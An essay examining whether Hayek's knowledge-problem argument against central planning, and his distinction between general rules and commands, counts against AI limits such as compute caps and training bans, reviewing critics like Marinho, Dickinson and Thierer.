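# General rules, discretionary commands and the knowledge-problem argument against limits on AI

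## What is the knowledge problem, and what does it say against planners?

The knowledge problem is the thesis that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is scattered among its participants, partly unspoken and always changing, so no central body can collect it. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the thesis its best-known form in 1945, as an argument against socialist planning. Econlib, an economics website, credits the name to Don Lavoie, who used it in a 1985 book. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) writes that for decades the argument was the basis for rejecting regulation of all kinds, from price controls to rules on the release of new products. Critics of limits on artificial intelligence now use it too.

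Hayek was joining a debate that was already twenty-five years old. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that a state which owned every factory and machine would have no real market prices for them, and so could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner and others replied that prices are implicit in any problem of making the best use of limited means, whether or not a market exists. Bowles (2022) recounts in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge* that by the 1940s the debate seemed to be over, and that even Joseph Schumpeter, who opposed socialism, found nothing wrong with its pure theory.

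### The argument of 1945

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) first conceded to his opponents that if somebody knew every resource, technique and preference, the best allocation would follow by logic. Economists had already worked out the conditions it must meet. The main one is that the rate at which two goods can be substituted for each other must be the same in all their uses. If one factory would give up three kilos of tin for a kilo of copper, and another would give up a kilo of copper for one kilo of tin, both gain by trading two kilos of tin for one of copper, so the original allocation was not the best. Hayek objected that nobody ever has all this information. It exists only as incomplete and often contradictory fragments, scattered among separate people.

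He then distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best science available, though somebody still has to choose the experts. He did not concede the same for knowledge of circumstances. His examples of people who have it were the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows of passing opportunities, and the person who notices a machine standing idle. The concession about science narrows the argument a good deal, but a ministry that knows as much chemistry as anyone may still not know that a particular warehouse has forty drums of solvent to spare until Thursday.

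Change makes the ministry's task harder. Hayek argues that economic problems arise only because things do not go as people expected, and that goods keep flowing because managers make new arrangements every day, such as turning at once to another supplier when one fails to deliver. National statistics hide most of this because officials compile them by lumping together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) restates the argument and notes that a central body therefore has to react quickly enough as well as collect the information.

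Some of the relevant knowledge never gets reported because the people who have it cannot put it into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Hayek only hinted at it in his 1945 essay, but he said more plainly in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), that a person largely cannot recite his particular mix of skills in detail or report it to a government agency.

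All this favours leaving decisions to the person on the spot, but he knows little beyond his own workshop, and events anywhere in the world may affect what he ought to do. Hayek answered that this person needs to know only how much harder or easier it has become to get the things he uses, and how much more or less other people want the things he makes. Prices convey this without his having to know which events caused the changes.

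### A shortage of tin

Hayek illustrated the point with tin; the figures here are invented. Suppose tin costs $30 a kilo, a mine floods, and the price rises to $36. A food canner can switch some of his output to glass jars at an extra cost of $33 for each kilo of tin saved, so he does. A maker of solder for electronics has no good substitute and would have to spend $200 to save a kilo, so she keeps buying tin. Neither has heard of the flood. The canner's orders raise the price of glass a little, bottlers start looking at plastic, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitutes. Everyone would have done the same if the price had risen because someone invented a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it very significant that the cause makes no difference.

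Bowles points out that a price both signals scarcity and gives people a motive to respond, since a canner who ignores it loses money.

A planning office that allots tin by order has to learn how much tin each user could spare, by what means and at what loss. It needs the canner's $33 and the solder maker's $200, and then the corresponding figures for glass and plastic. In a 1935 essay, which he reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948), Hayek described what such an office would need to use resources as economically as competition does. It would have to treat every machine separately, according to its location and state of wear, and count physically similar goods in different places as different goods. It would need the cost of moving and repairing each of them. Where consumers could spend freely, it would also need lists of what they would buy at every possible combination of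 prices, and it would have to keep revising the lists as tastes changed. The office could avoid these inquiries by ordering every user to cut consumption by a tenth, but the solder maker would then cut as much as the canner, at six times the cost.

The example also shows where the argument is weaker. A planner who replaces prices with orders loses the information that prices carried, but prices never included everything. If the canner's new process pollutes a river, the price of tin does not reflect the damage. Bowles counts such environmental spillovers among the effects that the market's logic does not capture. He thinks Hayek's essay shows both how an economy might coordinate itself and why ours, with its monopolies and planetary constraints, cannot be relied on to do so. Gogoll makes a related point about software firms, where developers and managers each hold pieces of ethically relevant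 knowledge, as Hayek would expect, but nothing like the price system brings the pieces together.

### Too much arithmetic, or nothing to calculate with

The term "knowledge problem" is used for two different claims. One concerns computing power. In the 1935 essay, Hayek estimated that an advanced society produces at least hundreds of thousands of distinct commodities, counting goods finished at different times as separate commodities. A planner would have to solve as many simultaneous equations for every round of decisions, which nobody could do in a lifetime with the means available in 1935.

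If this were the whole case, technology would have overcome it long ago. Lange argued in 1967 that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before electronics. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners should check their computed forecasts against the actual working of the market.

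But arithmetic was the lesser obstacle even in 1935. Hayek first argued that assembling the data was beyond human capacity, and he turned to the equations only after assuming, for the sake of argument, that somebody had done it. Israel Kirzner, an economist of the same school, said in a 1967 lecture that the problem would be "merely" one of computation if society already had all the relevant information about preferences, techniques and resources. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2022) reproduces the passage.

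The stronger claim is that some of the information does not exist until people act and trade. Hayek wrote in 1935 that much of what an engineer contributes is a technique of thought for finding new solutions quickly when circumstances change, rather than a stock of facts. In the 1968 lecture he generalised this, describing competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. Nobody would hold a race if everybody knew the winner beforehand. The canner's $33 is a fact of this sort. He had no reason to work it out before the price rose, and he arrived at it by ringing glassworks and trying jars on one of his lines. If a planner had sent him a questionnaire the week before, he could only have guessed, however much computing power the planner had.

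This version is harder to answer than the claim about equations, but it is also harder to test, as Hayek admitted. Where competition is worth using, nobody knows in advance the facts it is supposed to find, so nobody can check what share of them it found. Hayek relied instead on the broad record of societies that used competition. Discovery also does not guarantee a welcome result. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) grants that competition creates new knowledge, but calls competition in innovation ambiguous because its consequences are inherently unpredictable.

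Recent progress in AI has reopened the question of how much a central body could know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. While the managers' local knowledge cannot leave their heads, the firm creates more value if they also own the shops and ovens that the knowledge makes useful. AI changes this in two ways. It turns tacit know-how into data that headquarters can hold, and it raises the number of shops that headquarters can keep track of at once. For *N* similar managers, of whose shops headquarters can process *K*, central ownership is certain to do better when

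λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is how much joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the unmultiplied value that the manager could realise alone. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, joint direction must multiply value by about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five cafés, but only by about 1.24 if it can follow all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that powerful AI favours centralisation, with exceptions for rare situations, unusual preferences and periods of turbulence.

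The model directly addresses the claim about processing power and part of the claim about tacit knowledge, but it does less to answer the claim about discovery. One of its examples is Walmart, whose headquarters can now outdo a local shopkeeper by analysing sales data. But those data record what people chose to buy at given prices, and Walmart still buys and sells in markets it does not run. Acemoglu, who has no general objection to regulation, reads Hayek the same way. He takes Hayek's criticism to be about the creation of information as much as its use, so a machine that did all of the market's present calculations would not answer it.

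### A speed limit and a route order

Hayek objected to a particular way of governing, and he was never an enthusiast for laissez-faire. *The Evolution of Rule of Law in Hayek's Thought, 1935–1955* (Ealy, 2010) quotes a 1938 definition of planning as central direction that goes beyond "mere general rules that apply equally to all persons" to telling different people individually what to do. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek compared general rules to laying down a Highway Code, and planning to ordering people where to go.

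Whoever sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour on a village street, for example, needs to know how quickly cars can stop, how sharp the bend is and how many children cross, but not where the drivers are going. An office that told each driver which road to take and when to leave would need to know every driver's destination, how urgent the trip was and what was in the van, and it would have to learn all this again whenever somebody's plans changed. That office would have the same problem as the tin planner. The authority that sets the speed limit avoids this problem by letting drivers use their own knowledge of where they want to be.

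A general rule is a standing requirement, announced in advance, that applies to everyone who does a certain kind of thing and names no person or project. A command tells particular people what to do for a purpose the issuer has chosen. Hayek warned that the line between the two is very hard to draw precisely in practice, and he spent much of his later work on law looking for tests to distinguish them.

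### Training compute, caps and bans

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers work through a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model so that its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s measures a machine's speed.) The total is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. If 20,000 chips each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, the run uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

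A compute cap forbids any training run that uses more than a stated amount of compute. Under an illustrative cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run just described would be lawful, but it would break the rule if it continued into its 116th day. A training ban forbids training a described class of AI systems, such as any model more capable than the best existing one. The description may refer to compute but need not.

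Neither prohibition assigns a laboratory a project or allocates chips among firms, and in that respect both look more like the speed limit than the route order. But somebody has to choose the number or describe the class, and that person will stop some projects without knowing what they were worth, much as the flat cut in tin falls on the canner and the solder maker alike. Does an argument against commands also apply to prohibitions of this kind?

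## Why does the argument accept general rules, and which rules qualify?

Hayek's argument against commands left plenty of room for law. *The Constitution of Liberty* (Hayek, 1960) placed commands and laws at opposite ends of a continuous scale. The closer a measure is to a law, the more of the decision it leaves to the person who obeys it rather than the person who issued it.

Hayek illustrated this with the head of a large household. If the head prescribes every detail of his servants' work, they are mere tools and only his own knowledge is used. He usually does better to say what he wants done and leave the details to the servants, who know which stove smokes and which shop cheats, though they still work for his purposes. He can also lay down lasting rules about what each of them may earn, keep or exchange, which lets them pursue their own purposes. Hayek thought that a right like property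 would emerge from such rules.

### Three reasons for preferring rules

As with the speed limit, a lawmaker who issues only general rules needs to know less. Suppose the canner in the tin example seals his cans with solder that contains lead. To prohibit lead solder in food cans, the government has to know that the lead gets into the food and harms the people who eat it. It doesn't have to know whether a given canner will then weld his cans, switch to glass jars or stop selling pears, because the canner can work that out for himself. Hayek's reason for restricting lawmakers to general rules was their "necessary ignorance" of the special circumstances in which people will apply the rules. He thought lawmakers should still understand how people in a market adjust to one another, and he called this the most important part of the knowledge that ought to go into general rules.

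In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also saw a moral advantage in not knowing whom a rule will help or hurt. A government that knows exactly who will gain and who will lose from a measure has to choose between them. He argued that it can be impartial only on questions to which it has no answer, the sort that people settle by tossing a coin. An office can't work out from a general principle how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses should run. The answer depends on the circumstances of the moment, and whoever gives it has to rank some people's interests above others'.

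Rules also make the government's own conduct predictable, so that people can plan around it. Hayek compared a known law to a law of nature. A man knows that setting fire to his neighbour's house will put him in jail, just as he knows that a bonfire on his living-room floor will burn his own house down, and he can act accordingly. So what a person may do should depend only on facts he can know or find out. The canner can have his solder tested, but if the law forbade him to sell anything that might eventually harm somebody, however indirectly, he could not tell what he was allowed to sell.

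The editors of Cosmos + Taxis (2026) report Brian Kogelmann's objection that Hayek valued the rule of law for enabling people to organise their lives, but seemed less concerned about the market forces that disrupt their plans. A sharp rise in tin prices can ruin a canner as thoroughly as an official's order can. The 1945 argument partly answers this objection, since the price rise reflects a scarcity to which the canner ought to adapt, while the order reflects only what one official knew and wanted. Hayek (1982), in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, also accepted that the law can protect only some expectations in a changing order. But this reply gives up the idea that predictability is valuable whatever its source. On this view, rules are worth having because they leave people free to use what they know, and a perfectly predictable rule might still stop them from doing so.

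The remaining reason applies only to old rules. Hayek thought that most rules of conduct had grown by trial and error over many generations, so that people who follow them benefit from experience that nobody could fully put into words. Often no one has ever known all the considerations that gave a rule its present form. For example, he trusted only experience to settle what exactly property in land should include. Vlad Tarko, another contributor to Cosmos + Taxis, thinks that between 1944 and 1960 Hayek moved away from the German ideal of the *Rechtsstaat*, a state bound by fixed law, and towards an evolving common law that judges build up from case to case.

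A newly designed prohibition lacks this kind of support, because lawmakers wrote it deliberately, for reasons they can list, and no generation has lived with it. It can still spare lawmakers an inquiry into particular circumstances and give people a fixed limit to plan around. Hayek defended general rules on these economic grounds in 1944, and they do not depend on a rule's age. He wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* that it often matters less what a rule is than that it applies without exception, as with driving on the left or the right. That holds for rules whose main use is to coordinate people. The content of a ban on lead solder matters a great deal, so lawmakers have to defend the ban on its merits, without the benefit of the doubt given to an old rule.

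### The tests

Some standing instructions look like general rules but are part of a system of command. Hayek separated rules of conduct from rules of organisation. A ministry, factory or army needs rules of organisation because its director cannot decide every detail. The director assigns each member a place and a task, and the rules then fill in how to perform it. If a planning office gave every cannery a monthly quota, the rules in its handbook for meeting that quota could be rules of organisation even if they named nobody. A rule of conduct applies to an unknown number of people, whatever their aims, and does not depend on anyone having assigned them a task.

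In his books, Hayek gave several tests for rules of conduct, some as definitions and some as safeguards. Six of them matter most here.

- **General.** The rule refers to kinds of action and to circumstances that may recur, and names no person or place.
- **Equal.** It binds everybody it describes, including the people who make and enforce it, and nobody has the power to grant exceptions unless another general rule provides for them.
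- **Known in advance.** The government announces it before it applies it, never punishes earlier acts under it, and keeps it certain enough for people to predict what a court would decide. Hayek measured certainty by the disputes that never reach court because the outcome is obvious.
- **Mostly prohibitive.** It marks off what people may not do and leaves the rest to them. Positive duties arise mainly from something a person has done, such as signing a contract.
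- **Independent of particular ends.** It may serve a lasting general purpose, such as health, but people who obey it go on pursuing their own aims, and it does not direct them towards a result that the government wants at the moment.
- **Reviewable by courts.** An independent judge can decide, from the rule and the facts of the case, whether the law required what the official did.

A prohibition qualifies only if it is a general rule. Hayek wrote that in normal times the highest authority in a free society should have no power except "prohibition according to rule". He described the classical economists as excluding specific prohibitions along with specific orders. A notice that forbids one named cannery to use lead solder is a command as well as a prohibition, because it singles out one firm.

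Many legal systems let a citizen ask a court whether an official had the authority to act. Hayek's test of review by courts also requires the court to decide whether the law called for that particular action. Otherwise a legislature could pass a law that lets an agency do as it pleases, and everything the agency did would be legal. In *The Road to Serfdom* he pointed out that Hitler might well have obtained unlimited powers by strictly constitutional means. He also distrusted laws that depend on words such as "fair" or "reasonable", because they let whoever applies them decide each case.

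Hayek expected officials to use some judgement. No statute can specify beforehand every step they should take when they destroy a farmer's cattle to stop a contagious disease, or pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. He accepted such powers as long as a judge who shared none of the government's current aims could check the decision against the rule. A judge's interpretation of a law was not the kind of discretion he objected to, because a higher court can review it knowing only the rules and the facts. He would also allow a legislature to leave the drafting of rules to an agency, provided the agency published them beforehand and then kept to them.

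In 1955 the economist Lionel Robbins worried that describing government as merely carrying out known laws left out its initiative and discretion. Hayek thought Robbins had misunderstood him. The restriction applies only when the government coerces people, and a ministry that builds roads with its own budget needs as much freedom as any business. Hayek also doubted that health and safety law required much discretion, and quoted the administrative lawyer Ernst Freund's 1928 observation that British factory legislation relied almost entirely on general rules. *Law and the Liberal Society* (Hamowy, 1978), however, described an accelerating shift from general rules to ad hoc administrative commands.

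Some economic measures fail the tests however carefully they are drafted, and Hayek's main examples were controls on prices and quantities. If the government holds the price of tin so low that buyers want more than there is, somebody has to decide which buyers go without. No rule made in advance can settle that, so an official has to weigh the canner's needs against the solder maker's. Hayek thought controls on quantity were just as bad, because an authority would have to use its own judgment of which uses mattered most to decide how much each firm could buy or sell.

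He treated entry into a trade as a mixed case. A government may restrict the sale of poisons or firearms to people with certain qualifications, but anyone who qualifies must be able to enforce a claim to the permit in court. An office that grants permits according to "local need" still decides case by case.

### Phosphorus matches

In chapter 15 of *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek asked which economic policies a free society can adopt. He judged them by the method a government uses and hardly at all by its aim. He wrote that a free system allows general regulations that set conditions for everybody who engages in a certain activity, expressly including rules on production techniques. He thought such rules would be wise only in exceptional cases, because they always limit experiment, which may block useful developments, and they normally raise the cost of production. But if people have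 taken the cost fully into account and still think the aim worth it, he wrote, "there is little more to be said about it".

Hayek added that an economist will still be suspicious of such regulations, because people almost always underestimate their total cost and nobody can ever take full account of the developments they prevent. His examples were a general ban on night work, a ban on making and selling phosphorus matches for health reasons, and a rule allowing the matches only if the makers took certain precautions. (Fumes from white phosphorus destroyed the jaws of workers in match factories.) He held that these measures, like most factory legislation, have to be judged by comparing the total cost with the gain, and that an appeal to general principle cannot settle the matter.

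The passage separates whether a government may make a rule from whether the rule is a good idea. A ban on phosphorus matches can be admissible and still be foolish, if the danger is slight or the substitutes are worse. Hayek would also reject a measure that fails his tests even if it were the only effective way to reach a desirable end. He blamed some of the confusion on people on his own side, who had invoked the principle of non-interference against every harmful measure and so blurred the line between policies incompatible with a free system and policies that are merely bad. He put fairly few policies in the first group. He thought a free system can adapt to "almost any general prohibition or regulation" as long as prices can still move and people can still respond to them.

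Scattered knowledge still matters when a government asks whether a rule is wise. Suppose canners report that a ban on lead solder would cost them $40 million, and doctors value the harm it would prevent at $60 million. The ban appears to produce a net benefit of $20 million, but the canners' figure covers only the changes they can foresee. It omits the value of what people might have discovered in ten more years of work with lead solder, which nobody can supply because nobody has done that work. Hayek made the same point in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* about restrictions that go beyond enforcing general rules. Their benefits are usually visible and near, while most of the losses are remote and unknown, so people who judge each case separately will keep overrating the benefits.

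This is a reason for caution about a general ban, and Hayek called the presumption against such measures strong. But he cannot have thought the unknown loss was unlimited, because then no rule on production could be wise, and he allowed that a few are. A ban also leads people to look for substitutes, and some of what they find may be better than what they gave up. The passage on matches leaves out this gain, which is just as hard to foresee as the loss.

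Tarko reads Hayek as more hostile to regulation than this. According to the editors of Cosmos + Taxis, Tarko argues that Hayek came to value a kind of autonomy that supports open-ended entrepreneurial creativity, and held that precautionary arguments about social costs should not constrain it. That is hard to reconcile with the comparison of costs and gains in chapter 15, unless precaution means acting on dangers that nobody has yet established. The harm from phosphorus was well established by 1960, and Hayek did not say in that passage how a government should treat a danger it only suspects.

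### General rules that oppress or single people out

A law can meet every test of form and still be bad, for example by forbidding everybody to travel on Sundays or to practise a certain religion. Hayek admitted that general and equal rules could severely restrict liberty, but he thought it very unlikely that they would, because people who cannot exempt themselves from their own rules will not prohibit much that anyone may reasonably wish to do. Religious belief was almost the only ground he knew of on which governments had enforced seriously restrictive rules against everybody, and he thought even the Scottish Sabbath was irksome but comparatively harmless. Laws against luxury had usually applied only to selected groups. Prohibition, by which he presumably meant the American ban on alcohol, had been workable in his view only because the government kept the right to grant exceptions.

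This answer is weaker for rules about a trade. A legislator who bans phosphorus matches is bound by the ban too, but he loses nothing unless he makes matches or likes to use them. Anatole France made the same point about poverty when he mocked the majestic equality of a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Hayek quoted the line to complain that people who repeat it undermine impartial justice. Even if he was right, being bound by their own rules restrains lawmakers only when they want to do what the rules forbid. In the special issue of Cosmos + Taxis, Brigitta Jones and Alain Marciano keep Hayek's principle of generality but pair it with Amartya Sen's idea that freedom should also be judged by what people are able to do.

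General wording may also hide a particular target. The German customs tariff of 1902 set a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent at least a month of every summer at 800 metres or more. Although it named no country, the tariff let Germany get round a treaty obligation to give all its trading partners the same terms. Hayek, who took the example from the economist Gottfried Haberler, conceded that lawmakers can always narrow a description until it fits only a few known people, or one. He also acknowledged that nobody had found a fully satisfactory criterion for telling legitimate classes from descriptions meant to single out particular people.

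He offered two partial checks. The first is that when a law treats one class of people differently, majorities both inside and outside the class should favour the distinction. A distinction favoured only by those inside is a privilege, and one favoured only by those outside is discrimination. The second is whether lawmakers can foresee how the law will affect particular people, because a law that predictably helps or harms known people is incompatible with equality before the law.

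A strict foreseeability test would rule out Hayek's own example, the ban on phosphorus matches, because anyone who imposed it could have looked up the manufacturers in a trade directory, and they might well have opposed it. He gave a more workable test in *The Road to Serfdom*. Building regulations and factory laws may be wise or unwise, he wrote, but they do not conflict with liberal principles so long as the government intends them to be permanent and does not use them to favour or harm particular people. He granted that such laws have short-run effects on people everyone can identify, and asked only that these effects not guide the decision. The line between rule and command blurs as the short-run effects become more important relative to the long-run ones.

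A judge applying this version must find out why the legislature chose its description. The easiest way is to ask whether the description is related to the harm. Phosphorus injures the match workers, whereas the colour of a cow and the height of its summer pasture matter to a customs officer only as signs of where it comes from. Hayek dismissed this test as little more than an evasion, because people can argue endlessly about which distinctions are relevant to a law's purpose. They can, but the test gives a clear answer in these two cases, and it is hard to see how else to tell the match ban from the cow tariff.

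### Emergencies

Hayek allowed governments to issue commands when an emergency such as foreign attack, rebellion or natural catastrophe threatened the survival of a free society. He thought a society might then have to turn itself for a time into an organisation with a single purpose, just as an animal fleeing mortal danger suspends functions it could not do without for long. The government may then give particular people orders that nobody could lawfully give them in normal times.

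He feared that emergency powers would outlast the emergency. He wrote that emergencies had always been the pretext for eroding the safeguards of liberty, and that anyone who holds such powers can easily prolong the emergency. His main precaution was to separate the body that declares an emergency from the body that acts on it. In his model constitution, a legislative assembly that makes only general rules declares the emergency and gives the government limited powers. A standing committee can do this until the full assembly meets. The assembly gives up some of its own powers but can revoke the grant at any time. Afterwards it confirms or cancels what the government did, and provides compensation for people who had to submit to extraordinary measures in the general interest.

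Hayek set similar conditions for peacetime exceptions such as the compulsory purchase of land. A rule must define the exceptional cases, an independent court must be able to review each one, and the owner must receive full compensation. Having to pay makes the government consider whether its purpose is worth the cost, and Hayek wanted the payments to be generous because expert administrators tend to overrate their immediate goals. He required compensation for departures from the general rules, and his passage on phosphorus matches mentions none for the manufacturers. A government could therefore ban lead solder in every cannery by ordinary law, but it would need emergency powers to order one cannery to shut tonight.

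## Do critics of AI limits object to all rules or only to commands?

Hayek would have let a government ban lead solder by ordinary law if the benefit justified the cost. Few of the people who use his argument against AI limits say whether they would allow a ban of the same form, for example on training runs above a certain size. Most argue against something more elaborate, such as a new agency, a licensing scheme or a long statute, and their reasons may or may not count against a single flat ban.

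### The argument in steps

Critics seldom set the whole argument out in order. Put together from their writings, it goes like this:

1. Whether an AI project is worth pursuing, and how best to pursue it, depends on particular circumstances, such as who would use the result and what they would give up for it.
2. Knowledge of those circumstances lies scattered among developers and users. They cannot put some of it into words, and some of it will not exist until they have tried things out.
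3. So no central authority can collect it.
4. To limit AI, an authority must judge which projects are worth pursuing, and how.
5. So an authority that limits AI acts without the knowledge it needs, and does worse than developers and users would have done by themselves.

Premise 4 does not apply to a general prohibition. Suppose a country forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An inspector has to find out how much compute a laboratory used, but not whether the model would have been good at designing antibiotics. The legislature also did not have to rank antibiotics against chatbots.

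A critic can replace premise 4 with a weaker one: to know that a limit is worth having, an authority must compare the harm it prevents with the value of everything it stops. Nobody can fully make that comparison for a compute cap, because nobody can price discoveries that have not been made. The canners' estimate of $40 million was incomplete for the same reason. But this premise supports only the weaker conclusion that the authority may adopt a limit that is not worth having, or just as easily reject one that is. To conclude that it should adopt no limit at all, the critic must also assume that people should be free to go ahead when nobody can tell whether a limit is worth having.

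That premise, which I will call the presumption for experiment, is about who should bear the risk of a mistake. It does not follow from the fact that knowledge is scattered. Hayek held a version of it. He thought there was a strong presumption against restricting methods of production, but that a good enough case could overcome it.

### Critics of official direction

Marinho (2025), in *A arrogância fatal da regulação da inteligência artificial*, replies to Acemoglu's essay *Harms of AI*. The "fatal conceit" of his title is Hayek's phrase for the belief that a central authority can know enough to plan a complex system. Marinho, who runs a free-market institute in Brazil, attacks broad, centralised regulation. He says Acemoglu wants specialised agencies, safety and transparency standards, legal liability, international coordination, and limits on certain high-risk uses.

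Most of his case describes the AI supply chain. He models it on Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, which argues that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Lithium comes mainly from Chile, Australia and Argentina, and cobalt mostly from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Taiwan makes many of the advanced chips. Chip designers and programmers work through repeated rounds of feedback, and the firms that build the final product know their own customers. No regulator could master all of this, which is a strong objection to an agency that wanted to tell each of these people what to do. It is a weak objection to a compute cap, because legislators can vote for a cap, or a ban on lead solder, without knowing how every part of the supply chain works.

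Marinho also cites Brazil's informatics law of the 1980s, which reserved the domestic market for national computer firms. He argues that it left Brazilians with obsolete machines and no alternative. The law favoured a known group of producers, so it is more like the German cow tariff than the ban on phosphorus matches.

However, he objects to much more than official direction. He rejects the European Union's approach as "prohibitionist", holds that ordinary civil and criminal liability can already deal with actual harm, and wants Brazil to protect the freedom to start businesses, experiment and make mistakes. The supply chain does not support any of these positions. Instead, he argues that early rules may freeze a technology at a poor stage of development and that they favour large companies that can afford to comply. He adds that the US Food and Drug Administration prevents some harm but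 also delays useful treatments, and that people rarely count the lives lost as a result. These are reasons to think a limit might do more harm than good, and they would apply to a cap as well as to an agency.

### Critics of any AI-specific statute

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a longer and more careful case in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He argues that people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, usually badly. In 1901, for instance, Minnesota began requiring licences for elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He thinks legislatures should mostly leave AI to judge-made common law and similarly broad statutes against fraud and deception.

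Dickinson gives defamation as one example. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that this doesn't call for a new statute, because liability for defamation depends on whether the defendant was at fault in publishing the false words and has never required that the defendant compose them. A developer would be liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the developer learned of it and kept publishing it when it could have been corrected. Courts could extend the law of negligence and defective products to self-driving cars in much the same way.

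Dickinson then describes what he calls AI's knowledge-problem paradox. AI and big data let officials collect more information than ever, yet officials still cannot get the information they would need to legislate well. To regulate self-driving cars, a legislature would have to understand sensors and algorithms, how people drive in each community, how much risk each person will accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. Some of this knowledge does not exist until somebody makes a choice. When Dickinson bought a house, he writes, neither he nor anyone else could have known how much fire insurance suited him until he decided, so more computing power would not have helped.

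This is a fair account of Hayek's stronger claim, about discovery. But a legislature may not need to know that much. Dickinson has in mind a statute that maximises welfare, a standard no law could meet, including the common law, since judges do not know each driver's taste for risk either. Hayek asked for less. The village may still be much better off with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, even if it is too low for some drivers on some evenings and too high for others.

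His discussion of alcohol has a similar difficulty. Dickinson observes that after at least a century of research, scientists cannot say whether moderate drinking helps or harms the drinker, and he sees little hope of wise laws on generative AI. But whether wine protects the heart is a medical question, and Hayek conceded that kind of knowledge to experts. Dickinson can reply that the experts may not know much, which is true here, but that is a different problem from knowledge being scattered. Lawmakers have also written useful rules about alcohol despite this uncertainty. Many countries forbid people to drive with more than a stated amount of it in their blood, and a legislature can make that rule because it knows that drunk drivers crash more often, even if nobody has settled whether a glass of wine with dinner is healthy.

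Dickinson and Hayek also mean different things by "general". Dickinson quotes Hayek's requirement that rules apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances", which concerns the people a rule covers. Dickinson himself prefers law that applies across technologies. A ban on phosphorus matches is general in Hayek's sense but not in Dickinson's. Dickinson therefore has reason to object to a compute cap even if it meets Hayek's tests.

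Part of that reason is that specific rules become outdated. Where technology changes quickly, Dickinson prefers flexible standards such as reasonableness, because legislatures and agencies are slow to revise rules. He differs somewhat here from Hayek, who distrusted the word "reasonable" in laws. Dickinson grants that definite rules raise only simple questions of fact, such as whether a lender used a forbidden technology. He also grants that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on "unreasonable" speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998.

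His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers and extended in 1996 to almost every computer connected to the internet. Courts could then read its ban on exceeding "authorized access" to cover an employee who checked her own email at work, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge. The Supreme Court did not narrow the phrase until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. A cap in FLOP would not give prosecutors that latitude, but it could also come to cover ordinary activity if very large training runs became common.

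Dickinson's reason is also partly political. Large technology companies have the money and expertise to shape the laws that govern them. He cites a 2025 letter in which OpenAI urged the US government to ban the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. Hayek's tests exclude such a ban because it targets a named firm. A general cap is harder to target at one firm, but an incumbent might still lobby for a number that suits it. This worry concerns lawmakers' motives and would remain even if they knew everything.

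Dickinson's argument ultimately depends on the presumption in favor of experiment. He asks whether the benefit of stopping deceptive deepfake election advertisements outweighs the loss of political parody that people never publish for fear of the law, and answers that no one knows. If so, no one knows that the loss is greater, either. He resolves this uncertainty by presuming that innovation should go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm, and that the law should respond afterwards. He leaves some room for new legislation, which he thinks should be "rare, modest, and general".

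The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* responds to a promise of new AI laws from the US president's official account. It accepts the existing rules against killing, poisoning, libel and incitement, but maintains that we cannot go any further. On its account, nobody can plan AI because nobody knows what it will be useful for or what might go wrong with it, and we can find out only by experimenting in the market.

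The post treats all regulation beyond the existing rules as planning, but much of its argument against planning doesn't apply to a flat prohibition. It also claims that developers know no more than the rest of us. Hayek wanted the man on the spot to decide because he knows things that the ministry doesn't. If developers have no such knowledge, the remaining reason to leave them alone is that somebody has to try things before anyone can learn. That is a reason to value experiments, but it doesn't settle who should bear the losses when one goes wrong. The existing general rules may not be enough to settle that. Laws against poisoning people were centuries old when governments banned phosphorus matches, and they had not stopped phosphorus from destroying match workers' jaws.

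### Critics of limits on development

Dickinson takes his default from Adam Thierer, who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation" for it and is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, an extract from TIME magazine, gives his view that licensing could stifle innovation. Thierer also warns that governments would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop developers from training advanced systems without a permit, and he doubts that China would follow the same rules. The last two objections apply about as strongly to a compute cap as to a licence, since both require someone to find illegal training runs. Neither objection depends on how hard it is for officials to know the value of AI projects.

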